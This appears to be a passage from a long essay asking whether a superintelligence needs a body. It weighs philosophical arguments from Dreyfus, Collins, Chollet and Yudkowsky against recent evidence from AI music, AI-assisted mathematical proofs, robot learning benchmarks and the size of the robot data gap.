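Trade-offs like this are real, but they limit a superintelligence less than Kelly suggests. It only has to outperform people, who are subject to trade-offs too, not every specialised machine. It could also contain specialised systems and choose between them. The comparison with machinery is better evidence about bodies than about minds, because one physical machine can't easily be both a crane and a watchmaker's lathe, while one computer can run both a chess program and a synthesiser.

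### Composing, performing and judging

Music is a useful test case because it combines several skills, and a machine might have some without the others. Gardner warns that musical intelligence does not cover everything musicians do, since performing also draws on bodily and interpersonal intelligence.

Machines can already compose music that most listeners accept as human. Services such as Suno turn a written description into a complete song, with vocals. In a survey that the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos published in November 2025, 9,000 people in eight countries heard two generated songs and one made by people, and 97% could not tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three songs correctly, 87.5% would fail by guessing alone, so the result is less striking than it seems.

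Flavio Figueiredo and colleagues reported a more careful blind test in *Echoes of Humanity* (2025). Listeners heard pairs of songs, one made by people and one that Suno users had generated, and had to identify the generated one. They were more reliable when the two songs were similar, which suggests that differences in style can hide differences in origin. They often cited the voice and technical features of the sound as reasons for their choices.

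Those comments matter because a generated recording combines a composition with something like a performance. A listener who notices a strange-sounding singer has found a fault in the performance, but the tune might still be excellent. A fairer test of composing would have the same musicians play both the human's piece and the machine's. Even then, a machine that passed for an ordinary songwriter could still be a much worse composer than Bach.

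Performing is harder for machines when they have to play an instrument with a body. In *Robot Drummer*, also from 2025, Asad Ali Shahid and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to play the drum parts of more than thirty rock, metal and jazz tracks. It learned by trial and error, with a reward for hitting the right drum at the right time, and discovered some techniques that human drummers use, such as crossing one arm over the other. It played accurately, but the simulation left out physical problems such as sticks slipping and drums sliding across the floor.

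Accuracy is also only part of drumming, because drummers often play slightly ahead of the beat or behind it on purpose. Drum machines have kept perfect time for decades, but the robot adds control of a body. That control isn't needed just to produce the sounds, since a loudspeaker can do so more easily.

Judging music well requires hearing it accurately and deciding whether it is good. GPT-5 scored zero for musical judgement in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, but other tests have overstated models' abilities. *Are You Really Listening?*, a 2025 paper by Yongyi Zang and colleagues, reported that language models that could not process audio answered up to 56.4% of the questions correctly on a leading test of musical understanding, presumably by working out likely answers from the wording.

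Musical hearing is easier to test than musical judgement, because a note is either flat or it isn't. Whether a slow movement is too slow depends on the hall, the tradition and what the performer is aiming for in the rest of the performance. Gardner gives the example of a man with plenty of musical skill whose interpretation of a Bach partita "reflects little intelligence". A listener has to compare the playing with what it could have been to notice that.

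### Music without a life behind it

People who enjoy a song may think less of it when they learn that no human wrote it. One explanation is prejudice, since the melody and harmony haven't changed, and it is hard to see how the song's origin could remove what made it moving. Composers also don't have to be sad to write a sad song. They have long written laments on commission, sometimes for people they had never met.

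On the other hand, what a listener can learn from some songs depends on who made them. A song about prison by someone who has been there is partly testimony. The same song from a generator might be just as beautiful, but it would not give anyone a reason to believe that prison is like that. This loss is limited to certain kinds of music, and hardly affects a dance tune or the background music for a car chase.

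Music models learn from recordings by people, and they can reproduce the sound of grief because so many musicians have recorded it. Human composers learn from each other's work too, but they can also draw on their experiences outside music. If new kinds of music come from those experiences, a system without a life of its own might produce many good songs in existing styles but never invent a style like the blues. Its music would then be lesser in a way that listeners could hear. Blind tests on ordinary pop songs can't detect this difference, because most pop songs by people aren't in a new style either.

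Music that doesn't come from lived experience is weaker as testimony and perhaps less original, but otherwise it differs only in its origin. Being weaker as testimony does not count against a system's musical *ability*. A forger who could paint exactly like Vermeer would have Vermeer's skill with a brush, even though the paintings would be worth less.

### What a system without a body could do

A musical score is information, so composing one doesn't require hands. A system without a body could know the range and tone of every instrument, keep track of a hundred orchestral parts at once and try out thousands of versions of a passage before choosing one. With a microphone, it could also hear better than people. Cheap electronic tuners already detect pitch errors that most musicians would miss.

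A superintelligence without a body could also interpret music, using a synthesiser or a computer-controlled piano. It might accompany a singer through a loudspeaker, listening for each breath and adjusting the tempo. That takes quick reactions and an understanding of the singer but no limbs, which it would need to play an ordinary violin.

Judgement is hard to rank because there is no agreed way to show that someone has better taste than the best human critics. A system might predict more accurately than any critic which of two performances an audience would prefer. But good critics are sometimes right when they disagree with audiences, and the only evidence for this is that later listeners came to agree with them.

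Whether such a system surpassed people "in virtually all domains of interest", as Bostrom's definition requires, would depend on how we count domains. It might well qualify in music as a single domain because of its composing and its musical ear, but if playing each instrument by hand is a separate domain, it would fail to surpass people in dozens of them.

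## Whether high intelligence requires a body

Some philosophers and roboticists think intelligence depends on having a body, so they would deny that anyone could build a brilliant composer without one. They may mean any of three things. The *developmental claim* is that a system needs a body to become highly intelligent, though it might stay intelligent after losing it. The *constitutive claim* is that a system needs a body for as long as it is intelligent, because using a body is part of what intelligence is. The *human-kind claim* is that a system without a body could be highly intelligent, but not in the way people are.

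These claims have different implications for the emulated pianist, whose scanned brain runs as software. If the developmental claim is true, she could remain as intelligent as before, because her brain grew up in a body. If the constitutive claim is true, she is no longer intelligent after the scan unless someone gives her robot limbs. If only the human-kind claim is true, she might keep reasoning well while her thinking slowly became less like a person's.

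### Robots without maps and computers without situations

In the 1980s, robots typically built a detailed internal model of their surroundings, used it to plan and then moved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued against this approach in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). His robots used layers of simple controllers that linked sensors directly to motors, with no central model. The lowest layer stopped the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another sent it towards distant places. If someone moved a chair, the robot sensed it in its new position and had no map to correct.

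Brooks also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could perceive and move well, but then added language and expert reasoning quite quickly. He inferred that reasoning is fairly easy once perception and movement are in place. According to *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026), Brooks thought it was a methodological mistake to build intelligence from symbolic reasoning without connecting it to an environment through sensors and motors. He was making a version of the developmental claim to engineers.

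His robots showed that a machine can behave sensibly without a central model, but not that reasoning needs a body, since they did hardly any reasoning. The argument from evolution is weak too. Evolution could not have produced a mathematician before it produced an animal, because living things have to get their own food. Engineers can supply a machine with electricity, so they don't have to give it the ability to feed itself before they give it the ability to reason.

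Hubert Dreyfus had made a more philosophical case in 1967, in *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*. He thought that people are always in a situation, which determines which facts matter. Someone who smells smoke in a library notices the exits and ignores the colour of the carpet, without checking a list of facts for relevance. A computer receives facts without a situation, so it has to work out which of them matter. A rule for doing this would apply only in some circumstances, and the computer would need another rule to recognise those circumstances, and so on. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies and needs have already organised the world for them, so that exits matter to someone who can burn.

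If Dreyfus was right, both the developmental and the constitutive claims are true, at least for computers that follow explicit rules. But language models learn what people treat as relevant from an enormous amount of text, rather than from rules somebody wrote. The sociologist Harry Collins, who argued with Dreyfus from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017, thinks this difference is important. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) writes that older programs followed rules extracted from people, whereas language models embed themselves in human language in a much more human-like way.

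Collins also explains why Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Dreyfus believed that grandmasters see the board as a whole, while a computer has to search a tree of moves that grows too fast to follow. He was right about the tree, but surprisingly, a computer had to search only a little further ahead to win. Even if people use their bodies or their way of seeing to do something, a machine may be able to do it another way.

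### Madeleine and the lion

Collins and Dreyfus agreed that a language reflects the bodies of the people who speak it, but disagreed on whether each speaker needs such a body. Both discussed Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Dreyfus thought a lion would not share our concept of a chair, because its legs bend the wrong way for sitting on one. Collins replied that a lion cub that could hold conversations and grew up among people would learn to recognise chairs because its friends sat on them.

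Collins uses the term *interactional expertise* for the ability to talk and judge like a practitioner without practising. He acquired it himself over decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He never did their work, but he learned enough from their conversation to pass as one of them under questioning. Sports coaches and the managers of large scientific projects often rely on the same ability. Collins thinks that some skills, such as riding a bicycle, can't be learned through talk alone.

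The most important example in the debate was Madeleine, a woman the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She was blind and severely disabled from birth and could not perform simple everyday tasks, but she became fully fluent through long conversations with her carers. The AI researcher Doug Lenat concluded that a computer without a human-like body could become fluent too, and Collins at first agreed.

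Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, partly changed his mind after imagining a person who lives among aliens but may never learn their language, because their brains are too different from ours. Cats and dogs likewise grow up surrounded by human conversation and never learn to speak, so he concludes that immersion teaches language only to a suitable brain. Madeleine had one because she belonged to a species whose brain evolved along with its hands, speech organs and social life. Collins therefore distinguishes an *individual body*, with that person's own abilities, from a *species body*, which shaped the evolution of the brain, and from a *generalized body*, which has the senses that people share with animals, such as a sense of movement and of up and down. Madeleine's individual body could do very little, but she had a species body and a generalized body, both of which a computer lacks.

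Madeleine's case therefore refutes only the claim that each intelligent being must have the same physical abilities as its neighbours. It does not show that a computer needs no body. However, Collins thinks a species body matters only because it produced the right kind of brain, and he accepts that someone might build an equivalent in another way. Language models have since become fluent, so whatever dogs lack for fluency can evidently come from something other than a species body. Collins also notes that defenders of the generalized body have never specified how many senses a body could lose before it was no longer enough for intelligence.

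### A human brain in an octopus

François Chollet, whose definition of intelligence as efficient learning appeared earlier, raised a different doubt in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He doubted that a new human brain placed in an octopus at the bottom of the ocean would learn to use its eight limbs, or even survive for more than a few days, because a human brain has built-in expectations of hands that grasp, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Chollet concluded that human and octopus intelligence are each specialised for being that kind of animal. Improving an AI's "brain" alone could therefore not make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not by itself make a factory produce more.

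Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, so the problem that human brains solve must be much more general. He then used coin tosses to separate two ways in which a brain could be specialised. Suppose a coin lands heads only 7% of the time. A stubborn predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. A flexible one also begins at 73%, as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, but it learns by Laplace's rule:

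chance of heads = (heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2)

The flexible predictor's estimate is 73/100 at the start. After another 1,000 tosses, about 70 of them heads, its estimate is 143/1,100, or 13%, and keeps falling towards 7%. The human brain in the octopus might likewise be flexible and just need time to master its limbs, or it might be stubborn and never master them.

Yudkowsky did not claim to know which is true. He thought it hardly mattered, because people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a control desk by deliberate effort, as they learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes. An artificial system might need three days to learn to use an octopus's body, and he saw no reason why this delay should limit its intelligence. Chollet had shown that a mind needs some experience of a body before it can use that body, but not that it needs much.

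Chollet also mentioned children who grow up in the wild and never acquire language. Yudkowsky replied that human children have nearly always grown up among people, so natural selection did not favor brains that could develop alone. The cases Chollet mentioned therefore provide little evidence about what an engineer could design.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the octopus. A brain made for one body might well do badly in another, but this does not show that a mind designed without a body would think badly. His favourite example, AlphaGo Zero, is less convincing. This DeepMind program learned to play Go far better than any human in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games. But a computer can simulate the fixed rules of Go perfectly, and nobody can simulate the ocean floor so well. AlphaGo Zero also learned by acting on a board that responded consistently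 to each move, so it shows that a system can learn without a body but does not show that one can learn without an environment.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, build their argument on this difference. *Grounding* is the link between symbols and the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad explained the problem in 1990 by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each symbol leads only to more symbols. Ma and Narayanan define *embodiment* as spatial presence in the physical world. They argue as follows:

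1. A system is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands cause and effect, and learns from experience. They arrive at this list by comparing five existing definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's.
2. Motivation requires treating some states as better than others. Symbols alone do not supply this ranking, so it must come from something outside them, but that need not be a body. Even staying alive is just a difficult goal that lasts a long time.
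3. Prediction requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from statistics.
4. Understanding cause and effect requires acting and seeing what happens, in an environment with consistent rules. The environment can be digital.
5. Learning from experience requires a way to tell better from worse and a way to improve. Programs without bodies have learned chess and Go like this.
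6. Intelligence therefore requires grounding but not a body.

The argument is good against the constitutive claim, but a system can have each property without having all of them to a high degree. A Go program arguably has all four within Go but would be useless at anything else. To fill this gap, Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code fixes and small programs. A human helper transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past barriers against bots. They stipulate that every idea must come from the model, so the helper doesn't make it less intelligent, just as a typist doesn't make a novelist less intelligent. The model still relies on someone with a body for some tasks.

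They also concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, a feel for how things fall, bend and slip, but they reply that a system in a digital environment can be intelligent without it. That is reasonable for intelligence in general but less convincing for superintelligence, because a system could hardly outperform people in virtually all domains of interest without knowing how things fall and bend.

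The same month, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) proposed the opposite hypothesis in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report from a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They suggested that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though perhaps not sufficient. They argue that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that complex behaviour in octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. But all of these agents are also made of living cells, and few people would infer that intelligence requires cells. Ma and Narayanan make much the same reply.

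The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fellous and colleagues hold that a simulated system can be embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings. A character with simulated limbs in a simulated world would satisfy their hypothesis, even though it has no physical body. The imagined online trader is a harder case, because it observes and acts but has no limbs or shape. Ma and Narayanan would count it as intelligent, while Fellous and colleagues might not.

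Fellous and colleagues also suggest that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body may be the key to the "actual" kind. If this means that anything done without a body is only simulated, no achievement by a system without a body could count against their hypothesis. The distinction also makes little sense for some tasks, such as mathematics, where a simulated proof still proves the theorem.

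### Words first, body second

Some models that control robots now learn partly from recordings of real robot movements, so it is no longer true that AI systems have no bodily experience at all. Bakshi accepts this but argues that these models learn in the opposite order from children. The models first learn what "cup", "left of" and "gently" mean from text and images on the web, and only afterwards learn to move, whereas children handle cups before they can talk about them. Bakshi calls this reversal a "developmental inversion".

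The order matters if the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson are right that abstract concepts grow out of bodily experience. In their account, we think of understanding as grasping and of "more" as "up" because we have grasped objects and watched piles grow. Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who had lost access to the bodily signals that normally guide choices. These patients could still reason logically but made poor decisions.

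This is better evidence for the human-kind claim than for the developmental one. Damasio's patients show that human brains rely on bodily signals when making decisions, but not that every decision-maker must. Learning things in a different order may lead to the same result. Some people learn chess from a book and others by watching a grandparent, and it would be hard to tell which from how they play as adults. Bakshi would need to identify something that a system cannot do if it learned words first.

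Bakshi admits that the strong claim, that no system without a body can achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". The more moderate conclusion is that a body provides cognitive structures that training on language cannot. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, which lists embodiment among 23 constraints on general intelligence. A property belongs on that list only if any general intelligence would need it, and Bakshi concedes that nobody has shown this for bodies.

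### Two proofs from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as writing that he had discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs had accepted the proof.

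Earlier that month, an AI research system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, announced the result on his blog.

Claude has never had a body. The constitutive claim is therefore false for mathematics, and so is the developmental claim if it means that each mathematician must have had a body of its own. The proofs also count against Pothos and Widdows's view that embodiment and language are among five essential ingredients of the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They could reply that proving a conjecture is different from inventing a theory, and that two proofs are not evidence about symphonies.

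MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore involved a person with a body, and it isn't evidence that Claude could have managed alone. But it is evidence that a system without a body can make an essential contribution to mathematics at the highest level, which contradicts the constitutive claim.

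A defender of the human-kind claim might point to how strange the proof is. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Human mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and nobody can yet get such an explanation from this one. But the lack of a body may have nothing to do with that. Aaronson reported that human experts had read and understood the machine's proof of his conjecture, so machine proofs need not be unreadable.

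Neither result refutes the claim that *general* intelligence needs a body, because a system can be very good at mathematics and still be very weak in other areas, such as knowing how to pack a suitcase.

### Inherited experience

Another defense of the need for a body is that language models learn from text written by people who have bodies. When someone writes that a rope burned their hands or that a suitcase was too heavy to lift, a model can learn something about ropes and suitcases without touching either. Collins's account of expertise supports this defense. He learned the language of gravitational-wave physics without doing any physics, but that language depended on other people building and running the detectors.

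Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, go further and argue that the intelligence is in the humans, not the models. Their evidence includes a "dumb" variant of the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. ChatGPT failed the variant in 2023, but models were solving it about a year later. Collins and Thorne think this was because people had since written about the variant or corrected the models by hand, not because the models had become better at reasoning. When they invented a new variant, the models' answers again differed starkly from people's.

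That explanation may be right for the puzzle, but it can't account for the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody had written a proof for Claude to copy. Claude inherited the concepts and methods it used, but human mathematicians do too, and we don't usually attribute the intelligence behind a new theorem to the people who wrote their textbooks.

Collins and Thorne accept that machines could contribute to research in fields where everyone agrees on the procedures. Mathematics that a computer can check is close to such a field. They expect more trouble where knowledge still exists mainly in conversation. Gravitational-wave physicists once dismissed a professional-looking paper partly because they had never heard of its author or the journal, and because its style struck them as wrong. A model trained only on published papers might have treated it as credible. Such a model lacks access to the physicists'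 conversation, but a microphone in the coffee room might provide that without giving it a body.

The inheritance reply is compatible with one version of the developmental claim, that *somebody* must have had a body at some point for high general intelligence to develop. Language models are not counterexamples, because they all learn from human records. AlphaGo Zero learned without records of human games, but it mastered only one game, and people supplied the rules. A test would require a system that became highly intelligent in many fields without learning from anything people had written, filmed or recorded.

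This surviving version is hardly an obstacle to building a superintelligence, since people have already had the experiences and recorded many of them. The claim about human-like intelligence also survives. A machine that has never been hungry or tired may think about hunger and tiredness differently from us, however well it reasons, but the definition of superintelligence requires it to outperform people whether or not it resembles them.

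Inheritance works less well where the record is thin. Collins suggests that young people may fail to grasp the horror of war because soldiers rarely describe the front line to anyone who was not there. Much bodily skill is missing from the record because the people who have it cannot put it into words. A violinist can tell a pupil to relax her wrist, but she cannot write down how hard to press the bow at each moment. A system that had learned only from text would have to find that out some other way.

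## Whether a superintelligence would acquire physical skill

A superintelligence might have no physical skill when it first surpassed people at cognitive tasks, and acquire it after a week of practice or after twenty years. How long it would take depends largely on whether robots have been slow to learn physical skills because researchers lacked good ideas or because the robots lacked practice.

### Moravec's paradox

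In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Researchers now call this *Moravec's paradox*.

Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving how animals see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. Everyone is so good at seeing and moving that both feel easy, but people are still bad at abstract thought and so assume that it is difficult in itself.

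Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's age alone can't explain why it is hard to reproduce in machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil proposes that a skill is hard to reproduce if it is old and being better at it has brought large gains in survival or offspring. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but communication meets only the first, because an animal gains little from communicating better than others can understand.

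Erdil also explains that the pattern surprises us because we judge how hard a task is by how far the best people surpass everyone else, and people vary little in the skills that natural selection has worked on most. A commenter on the essay gives the marathon as an example. The record is about two hours and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, so the champion is only four and a half times as fast. In chess, a beginner given four and a half times as long to think would still lose to the world champion.

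Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, but the genome is too small to pass on much of it. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes. At one byte each, the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have specified every connection, and must mainly have supplied a body and a very good way of learning. Some skill is inherited, since a foal can stand within an hour or two of birth. But if most human dexterity comes from a good way of learning, a researcher might discover one too.

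The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox exists. He points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested it by comparing how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for machines. AI researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore the many that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Among the remaining tasks, those that are easy for people are necessarily hard for machines. A forum post, *Moravec’s paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly attributes the paradox to judging by the examples that come to mind most easily. Narayanan adds that the paradox gives false comfort about robots, since computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until a breakthrough in about 2012.

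Given these objections, Moravec's paradox does not hold as a general law, but it still describes the difference between mathematics and manual skill. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematical research before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Less than two years later, Claude contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while some of the best household robots failed at nearly half their chores.

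Feedback may explain this difference better than evolution does. Narayanan suggests that AI improves fastest where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess. A computer can easily check millions of steps in a proof, but the only sure way to test a robot's grip is to have it pick something up.

### How a robot learns to move

Many robots learn a new skill from demonstrations. A person steers the robot by remote control, for example by moving a second arm that the robot's arm copies, and repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images and the position of every joint. Developers then train a neural network to predict the person's next movement from the images, and the robot makes the predicted movement.

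A robot that learns this way can't surpass what its demonstrator could do through the controls. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's list of the controls' defects. The demonstrator usually can't feel the forces on the robot's wrist, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and has no sense of touch. Holson guesses that the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding a towel but not for threading a needle.

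Reinforcement learning doesn't need a demonstrator. The robot tries movements, a program scores the results, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. This can take so many attempts that a real robot would wear out, so developers often use a simulation. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid robot maker Figure trained its balance software in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Conditions varied between environments to prepare the software for differences between the simulation and the real world.

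Simulation works well for walking, flying and backflips, but much less well for handling objects. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, attributes this to the physics of contact. A gripper's hold on a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, which are very hard to measure. An error of less than a millimetre can make the robot drop the glass. *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, by Yuan, Huang and colleagues, also lists weak transfer from simulation to reality among the field's limitations, as well as the large amounts of data that reinforcement learning needs.

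The most general robots use *vision-language-action models*, which take in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", and produce movements. Developers train them on recordings of many tasks, often from several kinds of robot. Many of these models have already learned from images and text on the web, so they can recognise a cup before they learn to lift one. Helix 02 also receives signals from touch sensors in its fingertips and controls the robot's whole body, including individual fingers.

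These models are good at tasks they were trained on and much worse at new combinations of the same elements, like a person who has learned to put a cup on a plate and a spoon in a bowl but cannot reliably put the cup in the bowl. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports that π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 94% of trials on tasks from its training, but only 39% when the tasks combined familiar elements in new ways or involved an unfamiliar object. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 fell from about 95% to 13%.

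One remedy is to let the robot predict the results of its actions before it moves. In *World Action Planner* (2026), a language model that can process images proposes actions, and a *world model* trained to predict their results helps it choose. On two new tasks with a real robot, this raised the number of successes from 4 to 26 out of 40 trials. Another remedy is to show the robot a video of a person doing the task. *Zero-WAM* (2026) used such videos for seven simulated tasks that were not in the robot demonstrations it was trained on. It succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 17% and 11% for two other models, but stacking three blocks remained very hard.

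Robots can sometimes improvise too. 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (roughly, "Gen1.5 brings important progress", 2026) describes a robot that had learned to sweep toy blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot laid the banana sideways on the table and swept with it.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026 Figure published the results of a larger test, for which it rented 30 homes around San Francisco and sent in robots running its new model, Helix 2.5. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (roughly, "Figure rented 30 homes to examine its robots on housework") explains the rules. The robots had to put away 13 to 15 toys, fold towels or make a bed, in homes where Figure had collected no data. They got no credit for finishing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

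The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) (roughly, "Robots enter 30 unfamiliar homes for the first time and get straight to work"). Figure also tested a version of the model with the same design and training on the three chores, but no earlier training on Index, the company's large collection of recordings of human behaviour. It succeeded only 9% of the time. Recordings of people can therefore teach a robot a great deal, even though its body differs from theirs.

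Figure had trained the robots on all three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new to them. The headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry don't think the model generalises at all. That seems too harsh, since it coped with beds it had never seen. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, takes the more reasonable view that robots have improved but are still far from doing housework dependably. If a robot had an independent 56% chance of completing each chore, it would complete all three in only about 18% of homes.

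| Model | Test | Success | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | New combinations or objects | 39% | 94% on trained tasks |
| GR00T N1.7 | New combinations or objects | 13% | 95% on trained tasks |
| World Action Planner | Two new tasks, real robot | 65% | 10% without the world model |
| Zero-WAM | Seven new tasks, simulation | 47% | 17% and 11% for rivals |
| Helix 2.5 | Trained chores, new homes | 56% | 9% without Index |

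The tests differ too much to rank the models, but no employer would accept any of these success rates. Companies that want a robot for a particular job still have to train it for that job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a service in which customers upload their own data and adapt the company's latest model to their robots.

### Beating champions at one thing

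Some machines already surpass people at a physical skill. In 2023 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had learned to fly in simulation by reinforcement learning, with corrections from real flights. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat former world champions in a knockout contest in Abu Dhabi, using a single forward-facing camera.

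Table tennis is harder because the robot has to return spinning balls from an opponent who is trying to make it miss. In 2024 Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot won 13 of 29 matches. It beat all the beginners and just over half of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. It couldn't serve, so the matches used modified rules.

A drone that wins every race may be no closer to making a bed than a chess program is, although racing and bed-making both require quick perception and control. A racing drone has only four motors and doesn't have to touch anything. A simulator can reproduce its flight fairly accurately, and finishing first is an unambiguous goal. Making a bed involves repeated contact with soft materials that fall differently each time.

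General dexterity means being able to do thousands of ordinary manual tasks, including ones nobody has practised. Holson has proposed fifteen tests of it for humanoid robots, all of which an eight-year-old could pass. In one, the robot has to hang up a shirt with a sleeve inside out, and in another it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. A robot could fail both tests even if it were the best in the world at table tennis.

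### From research to skill

The case for thinking that a superintelligence would soon acquire general dexterity, even if it began with none, can be set out as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be much better than people at research and engineering.
2. Research and engineering can provide what robots lack, including better learning methods, simulators and hands.
3. The superintelligence could quickly get whatever data, materials and experiments this required.
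4. Once one machine had learned a skill, the superintelligence could copy it to others.
5. It would therefore soon have general physical skill.

The argument also assumes that the system tries to acquire the skill, or that somebody asks it to.

The first premise follows from the usual definition, since robotics research is a cognitive activity and surely a domain of interest. There would be no reason to expect a superintelligence that surpassed people at everything except robotics, though someone could imagine one.

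People are good evidence for the second premise. A 20-year-old has been awake for only about 13 years, and can already cook, drive, tie knots and learn a new manual job in weeks. So better ways of learning are possible than those robots use today. An engineer might not need a perfect simulation of contact. Someone lifting a wet glass feels it start to slip and grips harder, without calculating the friction in advance. A robot with good enough sensors could do the same. The comparison doesn't show how much of people's quick learning depends on the human hand, which no engineer has matched.

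Machines' clearest advantage is that their skills can be copied. Software runs equally well on a thousand identical robots, whereas a violinist can't give a pupil the technique she has spent twenty years developing. Skills have also begun to transfer between different kinds of robot. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model learned to fold clothes on small, hobby-grade arms and then did it on two industrial arms. It had used the industrial arms for other tasks but had no demonstrations of folding on them. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces a model that can control two-armed robots it wasn't trained on, provided they have simple two-fingered grippers. Copying a skill from a gripper to a five-fingered hand would be harder, because the gripper's movements don't use the other three fingers.

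### The 100,000-year data gap

The third premise is more doubtful. Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large language model, whereas the largest set of robot data he knew of in 2025 amounted to about one year. Many people and robots had worked together for less than a year to collect it. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

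Goldberg doesn't show every step of the calculation, but text alone gives a similar figure. If a model learns from 15 trillion tokens (the words and parts of words that language models process) and each token equals three quarters of a word, it learns from 11.25 trillion words. Someone reading nonstop at 230 words a minute would read about 121 million words a year and finish in about 93,000 years.

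The rate of collection can change, however. If 10,000 robots worked around the clock, they would gather 100,000 robot-years of data in ten years. More robots would shorten the wait, and so would any method that reduced the amount of real experience they needed:

| Robots | Real experience needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 100,000 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 10,000 years, if simulation supplies the other 90% | 1 year |
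| 10,000 | 1,000 years, if robots also learn ten times as efficiently | 5 weeks |

All these times would double if the robots spent half of each day charging or under repair. But a better researcher could shorten them greatly because, as the table shows, a tenfold gain in efficiency saves as much time as building ten times as many robots, and it requires research rather than manufacturing.

Nobody knows whether 100,000 years of data is the right target. Dexterity might need less data than language does, and people are dexterous by age 20, which suggests that it could need far less. But some robot data is of little use because it is so repetitive. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million parcels. The data improved its robots' sorting and helped them learn to stack parcels, but another 22 years of it would not teach them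 to fold shirts.

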